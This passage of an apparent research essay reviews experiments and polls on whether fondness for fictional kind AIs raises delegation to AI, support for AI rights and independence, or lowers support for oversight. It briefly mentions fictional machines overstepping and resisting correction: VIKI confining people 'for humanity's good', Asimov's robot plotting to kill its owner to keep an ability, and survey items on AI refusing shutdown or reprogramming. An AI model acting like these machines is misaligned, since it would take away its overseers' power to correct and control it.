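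The drone always ran the same kind of software, but the researchers varied its ability and how much risk it took. Participants saw how it performed on five search missions. They then decided whether to let it choose in two new tasks, mapping terrain and fighting fires, without seeing the results. Half of the participants believed the other decision-maker was a robot, and half believed it was a person.

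In the robot group, a combination of trust, the drone's perceived ability and its perceived intention predicted people's choices better than overall trust alone. "Intention" here means risk preference, not kindness, and the important factor was whether the drone's preference matched the participant's own.

The paper's coefficients can be used to estimate the size of this effect for a drone of middling perceived ability and a participant whose trust in it is what their other ratings would predict. In the searching and fire-fighting tasks, a participant who preferred the safer location had an 86% chance of delegating if they thought the drone entirely cautious, and a 51% chance if they thought it entirely risk-seeking. For a participant who preferred the riskier location, the chances were 37% if they thought the drone entirely cautious and 84% if they thought it entirely risk-seeking.

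Film robots seldom reveal how they would make everyday trade-offs. WALL-E is devoted and brave, but a traveller who delegates a booking wants to know whether the agent would make the same choice they would about accepting a tight connection to save £40. An agent that guesses wrong is a nuisance even if it is kind. Fiction could even mislead people if they take a machine's warmth as a sign that it shares their priorities.

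Liking may still have mattered in the drone game. The part of people's trust that ability and intention did not explain was also strongly related to delegation, and Xie and colleagues suggest that this part may reflect other things, such as a robot's appearance. But participants rated their trust after making each choice, so some may have reported trusting the drone because they had just let it decide.

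The comparison with a supposed human partner is a clearer case of trust without extra delegation. Participants who believed that a person was making the decisions reported more trust and thought the partner's decisions were more like their own, but they were not detectably more likely to let the partner decide. The fourth premise would be refuted if people trusted a partner more but gave it the same permissions as before, and this result comes close to that. However, participants always lost points by taking over, which gave everyone a reason to delegate and may have hidden a small difference.

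Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues, in *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, found a similar separation when people met a robot in person. They invited 33 people to a house where the robot Pepper asked them to show identification, help feed a cat, solve a Sudoku puzzle and dance. A person always controlled the robot, but the researchers told some participants that it was acting on its own. Those participants rated it as more sincere than did those who knew it was being controlled (6.36 against 5.16), but their ratings of its reliability, capability and ethics were not detectably higher.

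They were also no more likely to do what it asked. For example, 13 of the 16 people who thought the robot was autonomous showed it their identification, as did 12 of the 17 who thought someone was controlling it. With such small groups, the study could have detected only a very large difference in behaviour. The difference in sincerity is also uncertain, since it was one of four comparisons and only just significant (*p* = 0.04). Still, the result is consistent with the experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which a video about AI companions changed people's beliefs about language models but not how often they agreed with one.

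### Following a machine without being charmed by it

People can give a machine great influence over a decision without formally delegating it. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to take part in a simulated drone war and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. On each of twelve trials, participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each one as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, participants chose again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile.

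The robot's opinions were random. It told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants still changed their identification in 58% of cases where the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72% of the time, but their accuracy dropped to 54% after the robot disagreed. Using a life-sized robot in the room instead of a projection on a screen made no detectable difference.

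A second experiment, with 423 people online, compared three versions of the robot: a humanoid with facial expressions and gestures, a plain machine that talked in the same way, and a plain machine that explained the task aloud but then gave its verdicts in a text box. When the robot disagreed with them, participants changed their identifications in 68%, 69% and 65% of cases respectively. The responsive conversation made a small difference, which the researchers think could matter in real wars, but participants deferred almost as often without it.

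Holbrook and colleagues found that participants who thought the robot more intelligent were more likely to defer to it. In the second experiment, participants on average rated the robots better at the task than themselves (3.78 against 2.85 out of 5). People who kept their answers had been more confident in them from the start. These results suggest that people deferred because they were unsure and thought the machine was more likely to be right.

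The experiment does not rule out liking as an influence. Participants found all three robots likeable, rating them 3.90 out of 5 on average with no detectable difference between them, so liking did not vary enough for the researchers to test its effect. People who thought a robot intelligent also tended to like it. And because participants rated the robots after the task, some may have inferred that a robot was clever from having followed it. But if a text box can overturn two-thirds of people's judgements when it disagrees with them, a machine clearly doesn't need a lovable personality for people to defer to it.

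The participants in these experiments approved every missile themselves, so they had not formally given the robot any autonomy, but many of the outcomes depended on random advice. A survey asking whether they wanted a human to make the final decision would have missed how much control they had already given up. Surveys could miss any effect of fiction about friendly AI in the same way, if viewers still insisted on approving an agent's actions but approved them with less thought.

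### Expecting kindness and taking advantage of it

People who believe an AI is kind may treat it more selfishly. The NOMIS Foundation, a research funder, summarises nine experiments by the philosopher Ophelia Deroy and colleagues in which people played economic games with a human or an AI. In such games, both players can often do fairly well by cooperating, but each can do better by exploiting a partner who cooperates. Participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person, but they cooperated less with it and exploited its goodwill more.

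LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* illustrates this with traffic. A driver might give way to another person at a junction but push ahead of a self-driving car because they trust it to stop.

These findings are evidence against one way affection could lead people to grant machines autonomy, which is that people might repay a kind machine by treating it generously. They are weaker evidence about delegation itself. A driver who cuts in front of self-driving cars may be happy to ride in one, and someone may take advantage of an obliging AI agent by giving it all the tedious work. Seeing a machine as kind could therefore increase delegation for selfish reasons, even among people who feel no fondness for it.

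People do not always expect AI to be kind, either. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports that participants in five games expected ChatGPT to be more self-serving and less fair than a human player. They trusted it less and cooperated less from the beginning, which cost both sides money. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* found that people do not exploit cooperative AI in every culture. The studies agree that many people cooperate less when they know their partner is an AI, but they differ on whether people are taking advantage of a partner they trust or protecting themselves from one they distrust.

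### Experience as a rival explanation

People may delegate more because they have seen a machine do well, whatever they feel about it. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (2025), followed people's choices over repeated rounds of a game with unusually generous AI partners. In each round, one player had 10 points and could keep them or give them to one of two candidates. The chosen candidate received triple that amount, 30 points, and decided how many to return. Before choosing, the player could send each candidate a question and read the answers.

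In the first study, of 375 people, some groups included candidates run by GPT-4o, a large language model, but the human players weren't told this. The AI candidates returned an average of 19.1 points, compared with 11.4 for the human candidates in the same groups. The AI candidates' answers were also more than twice as long, so players could in principle have learned to recognise them, but those who gave their points away chose a human 53% of the time, no different from chance.

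The players had not noticed which candidates were generous. They expected about 13.7 points back from the AI candidates, far less than they would have received. Their expectations of the human candidates were roughly accurate at first, but the AI candidates' generosity raised those expectations over the rounds, until the players overestimated what humans would return by about 4 points.

In the second study, with 300 people, everyone knew that some candidates might be AI, and in half of the groups an icon showed which ones were. At first, the icon made players less likely to choose the AI. But in later rounds, they chose AI candidates more often than human ones. These players still underestimated the AI's generosity somewhat, but less than players who saw no icons.

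Prior affection for AI characters does not easily explain this order of events, since players who already felt warmly towards AI should have chosen it early. Players became willing to hand the AI their points after seeing what it returned. Its benevolence did matter, because they came to choose it for giving more, but they learned about that benevolence from how it treated them and their fellow players, and only when they could tell which partners were AI. Trusting a partner with 10 points for one round is also a much smaller step than letting an agent run a bank account.

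Real users appear to behave similarly. In the study of a coding agent that Digital Watch summarised, experienced users approved fewer individual steps than newcomers. Part of this difference may be selection, because people who found the agent unreliable could have stopped using it before they became experienced. Experienced users may also give the agent different tasks. The players in Jiang and colleagues' second study all completed ten rounds, so sceptics dropping out cannot explain why they turned to the AI.

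The available usage data do not record how much people like an agent or which fictional robots they grew up with, so they cannot rule out that fondness, as well as experience, leads people to delegate more. But the experienced users also interrupted the coding agent more often, which fits experience better than fondness. Affection would give someone little reason to step in more, whereas a user who had learned where the agent tends to go wrong could leave it alone for most of a task and stop it where it usually fails.

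## Whether sympathy for fictional AIs becomes support for AI rights and independence

Sympathy for fictional machines might lead people to support self-determination for real ones, even if it does not make them delegate more decisions to AI. Science fiction fans show more moral concern for AI than other people do. But surveys find far more support for protecting AIs from cruelty than for giving them legal rights, and most Americans with an opinion want AI to be subservient to humans. No published experiment appears to have tested whether seeing a sympathetic AI character makes people more likely to want real AIs to be free.

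### What a sympathetic story invites people to conclude

The Sentience Institute, which studies moral concern for non-humans, quotes the scholar Seo-Young Chu's remark that the notion of robot rights is as old as the word "robot". The word comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which artificial workers revolt against their makers. Such stories invite the argument that the fictional machine deserves to be free because it suffers or cares about others, and that real machines deserve the same because they are like it, or soon will be.

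A viewer can accept that an AI character has a mind and still oppose giving it independence. In "White Christmas", an episode of *Black Mirror*, a technician puts a copy of a woman's mind into a device that will run her house, then breaks the copy's resistance by making her experience months of isolation in a few seconds. Viewers may conclude that nobody should treat the copy this way without believing that she should run her own affairs, just as people can oppose cruelty to horses without opposing riding. Some viewers may decide that nobody should make such copies.

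A machine's wish for freedom can also be understandable and dangerous at once. In Isaac Asimov's story "Cal", a household robot learns to write and plans to kill its owner when he tries to take that ability away. *Science Fiction as a Guide for AI, Personhood, and Moral Consideration* uses "Cal" and "White Christmas" to explore which beings deserve moral concern.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from fictional AIs to real ones. Viewers know that the copied woman suffers because the episode shows events from her point of view. The owner of a smart speaker cannot see its inner life, if it has one. *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence* notes that even the most advanced AI systems do not seem able to feel pleasure or pain, and that legal systems mostly give them no protection. However, benevolent characters could still increase support for AI autonomy if people infer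 from fictional AIs to real ones, whether or not the inference is sound.

### Which machines people think it wrong to harm

Benevolent AI characters have many of the qualities that make people object to harming a machine. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) asked 1,163 Americans which of two imaginary AIs it would be more wrong to harm. Each participant made 13 of these choices. This was a conjoint experiment, in which researchers vary features at random and work out from people's choices how much each one matters. The study tested 11 features, including intelligence, a human-like body and cooperation with humans, and each participant saw seven of them.

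Acting on moral judgements had the largest effect. Participants chose an AI that did this "to a great extent" 23.7 percentage points more often than one that did not do it at all. They had to pick one AI from every pair, so the average was 50%, and the first kind was chosen roughly 62% of the time and the second 38%. The difference was 22.1 points for expressing emotions, 18.4 for recognising other people's emotions, 17.6 for cooperating with humans and 15.9 for having a human-like body. Behaving autonomously made a difference of only 10.6 points.

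Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as threatening, and so feel most concern for those that show good intentions towards humans. Their study is better evidence that benevolence matters than most surveys of film viewers, because the researchers assigned the AIs' features at random. But an AI can act on moral judgements without being kind, as VIKI does in *I, Robot* when it confines people to their homes for humanity's good.

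The experiment measured concern about harm, and only in relative terms, because participants had to choose one AI from each pair even if they thought that nobody can wrong a machine. The results also suggest that sympathy may not lead to support for self-determination. If people care about an AI partly because it cooperates with them, they may care less once it refuses an order. The average effects do not show how participants judged AIs that were both highly autonomous and uncooperative.

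Two earlier experiments that Ladak and colleagues review are more relevant to AI freedom. In one, people hesitated more before switching off an agreeable robot than a disagreeable one. In the other, describing AIs as "fully autonomous" made people more willing to grant them rights. But real affection does not necessarily protect a machine. The same review mentions users of the companion chatbot Replika who felt guilty about causing its "death" when they deleted the app.

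### Protection, rights and freedom from control

A person can oppose mistreating an AI without supporting legal rights for it, and can support legal rights without wanting it to be free of human control. For the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) asked 1,232 American adults about all three views in November and December 2021 and weighted the answers to match the population. They defined sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. The percentages below exclude people who had no opinion.

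| View | Share holding it |
|---|---|
| Sentient AIs deserve protection from people who enjoy hurting them | 82% |
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 75% |
| Physically damaging sentient AIs without their consent is wrong | 68% |
| Welfare standards should protect sentient AIs | 59% |
| Sentient AIs should have legal rights | 37% |
| AIs should *not* be subservient to humans | 20% |

The last figure is the share who disagreed with the statement "Robots/AIs should be subservient to humans"; the other 80% agreed. Unlike the rest, this statement did not specify sentient AIs, so some people may have been thinking of simple machines such as robot vacuum cleaners. Support for the independence of a sentient AI could therefore be higher than 20%. Disagreeing with the statement is also a modest position, since a respondent might want AIs to be partners rather than servants and still want people to be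 able to switch them off.

"Legal rights" is ambiguous too, since it could mean a law against cruelty or a right to refuse shutdown. The survey also asked more specific questions, including whether it is wrong to reprogram sentient AIs without their consent and whether there should be a global ban on using them for labour without their consent. Pauketat and colleagues report that the labour ban had less support than a ban on developing sentient AI, which 58% favoured. They also found more support for safeguards in research than for requiring consent to reprogramming.

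Many respondents must have wanted AIs to be both protected and subservient. After accounting for those with no opinion (about 14% on subservience and an average of 17% on the questions about protecting AIs from malicious people), about 69% of the whole sample wanted AIs to be subservient, and about 67% wanted sentient AIs protected from people who enjoy hurting them. These shares add up to 136%, so at least a third of the sample held both views. The two views are compatible, since people can want a servant to be treated well.

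In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, 71% of Americans with an opinion said that sentient AIs deserve respect, but only 38% supported legal rights for them. Both figures may be too high, because a survey devoted to sentient AI can lead people to agree with its statements, as Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge. Respondents were also much more willing to oppose the torture of AIs than to say they might join a public demonstration against their mistreatment.

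### Science fiction fans and people who follow stories about AI

In *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, Pauketat and Anthis (2022) found that science fiction fans showed more moral concern for AIs than other people did. They analysed answers from 283 Americans, who rated their agreement with four statements such as "I am glad to be a sci-fi fan" on a seven-point scale. People who scored one point higher on this scale attributed, on average, 4.3 points more mental capacity to future AIs (on a scale from 0 to 100) and agreed 0.38 points less (on a seven-point scale) with excluding AIs from moral concern. The standardised coefficients were 0.30 and −0.36, after adjustment for demographics and a few general attitudes.

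These links are much stronger than the one between science fiction viewing and fear in the Chapman survey, but calling oneself a proud fan is different from watching a lot of science fiction. Greater concern for everyone does not seem to explain the links, since fan identity had no detectable association with a general measure of moral concern that covered people, animals, plants and machines. Enthusiasm for technology is not an obvious explanation either, since it hardly predicted concern for AI once the researchers accounted for fan identity and other attitudes.

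But people who already find machine minds plausible may be more likely to become science fiction fans. Ladak and colleagues cite a study in which players of *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game about androids seeking freedom, carried their real-life moral intuitions into the game. Sympathy for a fictional android may therefore result from someone's moral views rather than shape them. In addition, Pauketat and Anthis asked about science fiction as a whole, so a fan of *The Terminator* could score as highly as a fan of *WALL-E*.

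Average support for AI rights was low even in this study. Participants' support for a set of policies that included a ban on cruel punishment averaged 2.50 out of 5, and their willingness to campaign for AI rights averaged 2.67 out of 7. The survey included a statement about independence, that AIs "should be able to evolve independently of humanity", as part of a measure of threat. Pauketat and Anthis dropped it because the answers did not fit with answers to the other statements. The study therefore cannot show whether fans were more willing than others to let AIs run their own affairs.

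The AIMS survey found a similar pattern in a more representative sample. People with more exposure to stories and information about AI scored differently on five of six measures related to moral consideration, whereas owning an AI device made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that narratives may therefore shape opinion more than ownership does. But their measure of exposure combined films and comics with news, product descriptions, academic papers and how often people interacted with AI devices, so it cannot isolate the influence of fiction, or of friendly characters in particular.

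Between 2021 and 2023, Americans' reported exposure to AI narratives rose, but their support for AI rights did not. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) repeated the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* with 1,169 Americans in April and May 2023. Respondents attributed more mental capacity to existing AIs than those in 2021 and felt more threatened by them. Support for policies to protect sentient AIs fell slightly, possibly by chance. Much of the additional exposure was probably news about ChatGPT, which may have little in common with stories about kind robots.

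### Imagined minds and existing ones

Most people do not believe that the sentient AIs in these questions exist yet. The latest published AIMS wave, in November and December 2024, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,099 people and another 1,510 people through the research recruitment site Prolific. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 17% of the representative sample thought sentient AIs already existed, 45% thought they did not and 38% were unsure. When asked whether sentient AI was possible at all, 35% said yes, 25% said no and 40% were unsure.

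Someone who says that a sentient AI deserves respect may feel no obligation towards any AI product on sale today. In the survey of science fiction fans, participants rated how much they agreed that AIs' feelings are worth the same as human feelings, averaging 1.92 out of 7 for current AIs and 3.15 for future ones. Fan identity was among the strongest predictors of concern for AI, but Pauketat and Anthis report that it best predicted views on future minds, fairness and rights, rather than on the minds of current systems. Fans may be more open than others to the idea that a being like Data could one day exist, but agree with them that today's chatbots are nothing like him.

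Prolific users expressed less moral concern for AI than the representative sample did, even after adjustment for demographic differences. The conjoint experiment and the survey of fans both drew their participants from Prolific, so their results may not apply to Americans in general.

Believing that an AI has a mind can also make people want to control it. In the 2021 survey, people who felt more threatened by AI were more likely to want it to be subservient. Benevolent characters might therefore increase support for AI independence by making machines with minds seem less dangerous. But the correlation does not show that reducing fear would have this effect, and a viewer reassured by Data's good nature might just be happier to have him as a servant.

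Support for banning the development of sentient AI has grown, from 58% of the representative samples in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. Some supporters may want to spare machines from suffering, and others to protect people from machines. In the 2021 survey, people who were more concerned for sentient AIs were neither more nor less likely to support such bans. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, found that people who trusted AI companies and technologies more were less inclined to support regulatory restrictions.

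### The experiment that is missing

The experiments closest to this question used factual-sounding material instead of fiction. Chen and colleagues found that a video about AI companions made people attribute more emotions to language models, but did not ask participants whether the models should have rights. In *Anti Robot Speciesism*, a video about robot minds did not clearly increase support for a pro-robot organisation.

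Researchers could randomly assign people to watch either "The Measure of a Man", in which a judge lets the android Data decide his own future, or an equally engaging episode about a human officer. They would then need to ask separate questions about Data, about sentient AIs that might exist one day, and about a chatbot people use now.

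## Whether warmth towards AI weakens support for oversight

People who think well of AI are somewhat less eager to regulate it than others, but many of them still want more regulation than exists now. In experiments, encouraging messages about AI have done little to reduce the demand for rules, while alarming messages have increased it. This evidence is indirect because it comes from research on killer robots, news-style articles and opinion polls, not from people who had just watched a film with a benevolent AI character.

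### Trusting a machine and still wanting rules

People can trust AI and still support oversight, because expecting machines to misbehave is only one possible reason to want rules. Someone may find a chatbot honest and useful but doubt that the company behind it will keep their conversations private. Someone else may trust a product because strict rules apply to it. A person who is happy with their own AI agent may also want limits on what a fraudster can do with one.

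Many Americans trust AI in some respects and also want stricter rules for it. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 adult citizens, conducted from March 31 to April 2, 2026, 47% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information. Three-quarters said that AI should be "much more regulated" (48%) or "somewhat more regulated" (27%), so at least 22% must have held both views. Only 23% trusted AI to make ethical decisions, though this kind of trust is closer to what a benevolent character might inspire.

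People also want the government to regulate AI, even though many doubt it can do so effectively. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI Topline* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 67% of respondents had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. Someone who thinks the government is incompetent may oppose new AI rules for that reason alone, however much they fear the technology.

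### Films and the campaign against "killer robots"

The research closest to testing whether fiction affects support for AI rules is about hostile machines. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Opponents accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to frighten the public.

In a survey of 1,000 US citizens, described on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Charli Carpenter tested whether calling autonomous weapons "robots" changes people's opinions of them. Half of the respondents read questions about weapons in dry military language, and the other half read about "lethal robots" and "killer robots". One question was about letting machines make targeting decisions, and another about a campaign for a ban. Most people opposed the weapons, nearly 40% of them strongly, and most supported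 the campaign. The wording made almost no difference, although with 500 people per version the survey could have missed a gap of up to about six percentage points.

Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then tested whether the films themselves influenced opinion. They published the results in 2018 as "Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?" and summarised them for Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered this question before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half answered it afterwards. Answering it first should have brought killer robots to mind. The researchers also tested the "killer robots" label again.

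Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and asking the film questions first strengthened opposition only among the most devoted viewers. When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical objections.

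The two findings about devoted viewers differ in strength. The link between viewing and opposition may simply reflect who likes science fiction, because nobody was assigned to watch more films. The stronger opposition among fans who were reminded of films is better evidence that thinking of films can change an answer, because the researchers controlled the order of the questions. But this result comes from a small subgroup in an experiment with no overall effect, and such results are often due to chance.

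Young and Carpenter infer that killer-robot fiction has no significant effect on the general population. Their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that reminding people of such films has no detectable effect. Most American adults had known about the Terminator for decades before the survey. If that had made them warier of armed machines, both halves of the sample would have been warier, and comparing the halves could not have revealed the effect.

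If the words "killer robots" and a list of films barely change opinions of autonomous weapons, briefly thinking of WALL-E will probably not change many opinions of AI regulation. But the comparison is imperfect because most people already opposed autonomous weapons, which left more room for a friendly reminder to reduce opposition than for a frightening one to increase it. The study also counted films without separating fans of kind robots from fans of cruel ones. And affection for a robot can be a reason to want stricter rules. A viewer who loved *The Iron Giant* (1999), in which a robot built as a weapon chooses not to be one, might well support a ban on arming robots.

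Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, reports in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that public support for autonomous weapons rises when a survey presents them as more necessary. By the same logic, a film whose plot shows a restriction preventing a rescue may weaken support for oversight more than one whose robot is merely lovable.

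### How trust and fear relate to support for restrictions

Bullock and colleagues measured how Americans' trust in AI related to their support for restricting it. Their data come from 1,099 adults who completed a supplement to the AIMS survey between May and July 2023. The figures on AI rights also come from the AIMS survey. The paper's title uses "digital minds" to mean systems such as large language models.

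The researchers studied support for slowing AI down and for banning some uses and forms of it. They measured support for a slowdown with three statements, including "I support government regulation that slows down AI development". The proposed bans covered AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train such AI, and sentient AI. For each policy, the researchers predicted more support among people who trusted governments or saw AI as risky, and less among people who trusted AI companies or AI itself.

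The table gives standardised coefficients. A coefficient of 0.20 means that, among people who are alike on the other measures in the model, those who score one standard deviation higher on the predictor score 0.20 standard deviations higher on support. The researchers first ran the model without perceived risk, then added it.

| Predictor | Slowing AI down, without risk | Slowing AI down, with risk | Bans, without risk | Bans, with risk |
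|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |

The third row favours the premise that friendly characters lower support for oversight, since people who trusted AI more supported both policies less. Controlling for perceived risk roughly halves the link, which suggests that trusting people want fewer restrictions partly because they see less danger. A kind character might reduce support in the same way, by making AI seem safer, so the coefficients that don't control for risk are the better guide to how large the effect could be.

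Even these coefficients imply only a small effect. If a film raised viewers' trust in AI by 0.2 standard deviations, and if greater trust causes people to want fewer restrictions, support for slowing AI down would fall by 0.2 × 0.37, or about 0.07 standard deviations. That is roughly 0.1 points on the survey's seven-point scale, where average support was 4.79, so the typical respondent would still favour slowing down.

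The survey cannot show that trust causes anything, because people who dislike regulation may justify their position by saying that they trust AI. It also measured trust with statements such as "I trust chatbots", which could refer to reliability or sincerity. Slowdowns and bans are drastic forms of oversight, so a person could reject both and still want inspectors to have access to AI systems and users to have an off-switch.

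In this survey, trust in governments went with more support for slowing AI down only when the researchers compared people with similar trust in companies and in AI. On its own, a simple question about trusting governments went with less support (a correlation of −0.28). People who trust one institution involved in AI tend to trust the others, and trust in governments and trust in companies had a correlation of 0.68. A friendly film that made viewers more trusting in general could therefore reduce support for restrictions even though it improved their opinion of the regulator.

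### Encouraging and alarming articles

Experiments can directly test whether a more favourable view of AI lowers the demand for rules. In one experiment in May 2024, about 3,000 Americans each read one of three texts. The first was a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI could improve health care, work, public safety and education. The second was a mock article of about the same length on the harm AI could do in those areas, and the third was a short definition of AI.

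The encouraging article raised people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale and made them more supportive of developing AI. It did not reduce the importance they gave to federal regulation. The alarming article lowered expectations by 0.80 points and raised the importance people gave to regulation by 0.21 points. The comparison is flawed because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but applied no such filter to the group that read no article. The remaining readers may have been more patient or more interested in AI than that group.

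People who read the encouraging article came to think better of AI but wanted regulation just as much, which comes close to refuting the premise. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They registered their predictions in advance and randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a positive text about AI's effect on the environment, a negative one or none. Each text cited either a scientist or a journalist. According to the abstract, positive messages lowered support for regulation.

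The detailed results are weaker. Participants rated how likely they were to support stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, from −100 (very unlikely) to 100 (very likely). People who read nothing averaged 41.7. The positive texts together lowered support by 4.2 points, which was not statistically significant even on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.069). The journalist's version alone lowered it by 6.0 points (*p* = 0.034), but the choice of messenger made little difference to policy attitudes in general, so this may be a chance result. The negative texts raised support by 5.4 points (*p* = 0.027).

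The positive texts changed other answers much more than support for regulating AI's makers, which fell only slightly, if at all. They improved people's view of AI's environmental impact by 20.5 points and raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, both on scales of the same length. They also made people more interested in AI-enabled thermostats and in paying for a chatbot.

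These rules were about the environment, not about what AI systems may do without permission. Both experiments also used factual claims about benefits and harms, whereas a film offers a character. Still, in both experiments, alarming messages had clearer effects on views about regulation than encouraging ones did. If films work in the same way, a story with a kind AI and a cruel one could increase support for oversight overall. Examples of such pairs are WALL-E and AUTO in *WALL-E*, and Sonny and VIKI in *I, Robot*.

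### People who use and like AI

Polls from 2026 show that most frequent users of AI also want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 1,320 American adults were asked in June and July whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. Among people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 63% said "too little", compared with 70% of lighter users and 71% of people who had not used it.

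Heavy users were no more opposed to regulation than others. Six percent of them said that the government had done too much, compared with 13% of non-users. They were more likely to think the current amount was about right, which is compatible with wanting firm oversight.

Two polls from October found similarly small differences by how often people used AI. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), on a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 people, reports that 73% of daily users and 76% of non-users thought the government was doing too little. People who used AI less than once a month were the most likely to think so, at 84%, so support did not fall steadily as use increased. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on a poll by the progressive research group Navigator Research, reports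 that 66% of all respondents and 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation.

Using AI is a poor measure of warmth towards it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a survey of 5,154 adults in July and August, found that 31% of employed people need AI for their job and that 48% of daily users are worried about it. In a more relevant finding from Navigator Research, a majority (57%) of people who said they love AI wanted more regulation, though this was nine points below the average.

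Expectations of AI make a larger difference. In an earlier survey, from February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 83% of people who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country thought the government had done too little, compared with 57% of those who expected equal good and harm and 43% of those who expected a very positive impact. Only about 90 people were in the most optimistic group, so its figure could easily be off by ten points. Even so, the 40-point gap between the extremes is the strongest polling evidence that favourable views of AI and lower demand for rules go together. The survey cannot show which comes first, and someone may expect AI to cure diseases without feeling warmth towards it.

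Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that the heaviest AI users are also more likely than adults overall to trust an AI company's chief executive over their member of Congress on regulation. Among people who use AI several times a day, 44% would trust the executive more and 34% would trust the member of Congress more. In the whole sample, 26% chose the executive, 34% chose the member of Congress and 40% were unsure. If this is right, enthusiasm for AI may lead people to accept oversight by the industry itself.

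This poll warrants caution. The network released it on the day of its gala, whose sponsors include Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. The poll also found that two-thirds of these users would support an AI data centre in their area, whereas only 17% of heavy users in Annenberg's summer survey supported one. The two surveys define heavy use differently, and Annenberg let people answer "neither", but these differences seem too small to explain the gap.

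### Checking AI in daily use

Frequent users are both more careful about checking AI's work and more willing to take risks with it. In the Washington AI Network survey, 34% of daily users said they always check AI's answers against another source, compared with 15% of all respondents. Yet 58% of the heaviest users had acted on AI's advice in the past week without checking it elsewhere, compared with about a quarter of the public. People who ask AI for advice many times a day have more chances to skip a check, so these figures do not show whether they check a smaller share of its answers.

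Few people want AI to make life-changing decisions alone. The Rutgers survey covered hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures. In each case, fewer than one in ten people would let AI make the final decision without human supervision, although 27% of Americans use AI every day. About a third would let it assist with hiring. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll by AP-NORC, a public opinion research centre, in which eight in ten Americans thought the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control.

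Support for human control is so broad that many of the people who want it must be fond of some fictional machine. Fiction could still have weakened their support, because they might have wanted even more control if they had never seen such a character.

### Fear of AI and distrust of its makers

Kind characters might slightly lower the demand for rules, or they might hardly affect it because the demand comes mainly from people's views of companies and governments. The University of Southern California survey gives some support to the second possibility. In it, 71% of Americans did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest when developing data centres. The researchers call this distrust a key predictor of wanting regulation, and liking a character such as Baymax gives viewers no reason to think better of these companies.

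The Rutgers survey provides similar evidence. It asked about confidence in AI to act in the public interest, which comes close to measuring sincerity trust. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share with confidence rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans and fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats. Yet in 2026, support for strict regulation was similar in both parties, at 57% of Republicans and 62% of Democrats. Republican support may have been higher before their confidence rose, but a majority still wanted strict rules afterwards.

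Distrust of institutions is only part of the explanation. In the data from Bullock and colleagues, perceived risk was a much stronger predictor than trust in companies, and once they accounted for risk, trust in companies no longer predicted support for bans. People want restrictions largely because they think AI could hurt them. A kind fictional machine could conceivably ease that fear, so a small drop in support for oversight is more plausible than none. But the encouraging articles barely reduced demand for regulation, so there is little reason to expect a film to turn a majority against it.

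Fiction about friendly AI may also make people think less of companies. The villain in *Moon* is the mining company, and in *WALL-E* people had to leave Earth because a corporation, Buy n Large, had filled it with rubbish. Viewers of these films could become fonder of robots and more suspicious of the businesses that make them. They might then want stricter rules for AI companies but fewer restrictions on the machines, and a poll question about "regulating AI" would not separate these two views.

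## What an AI system's claim to be harmless is worth as evidence

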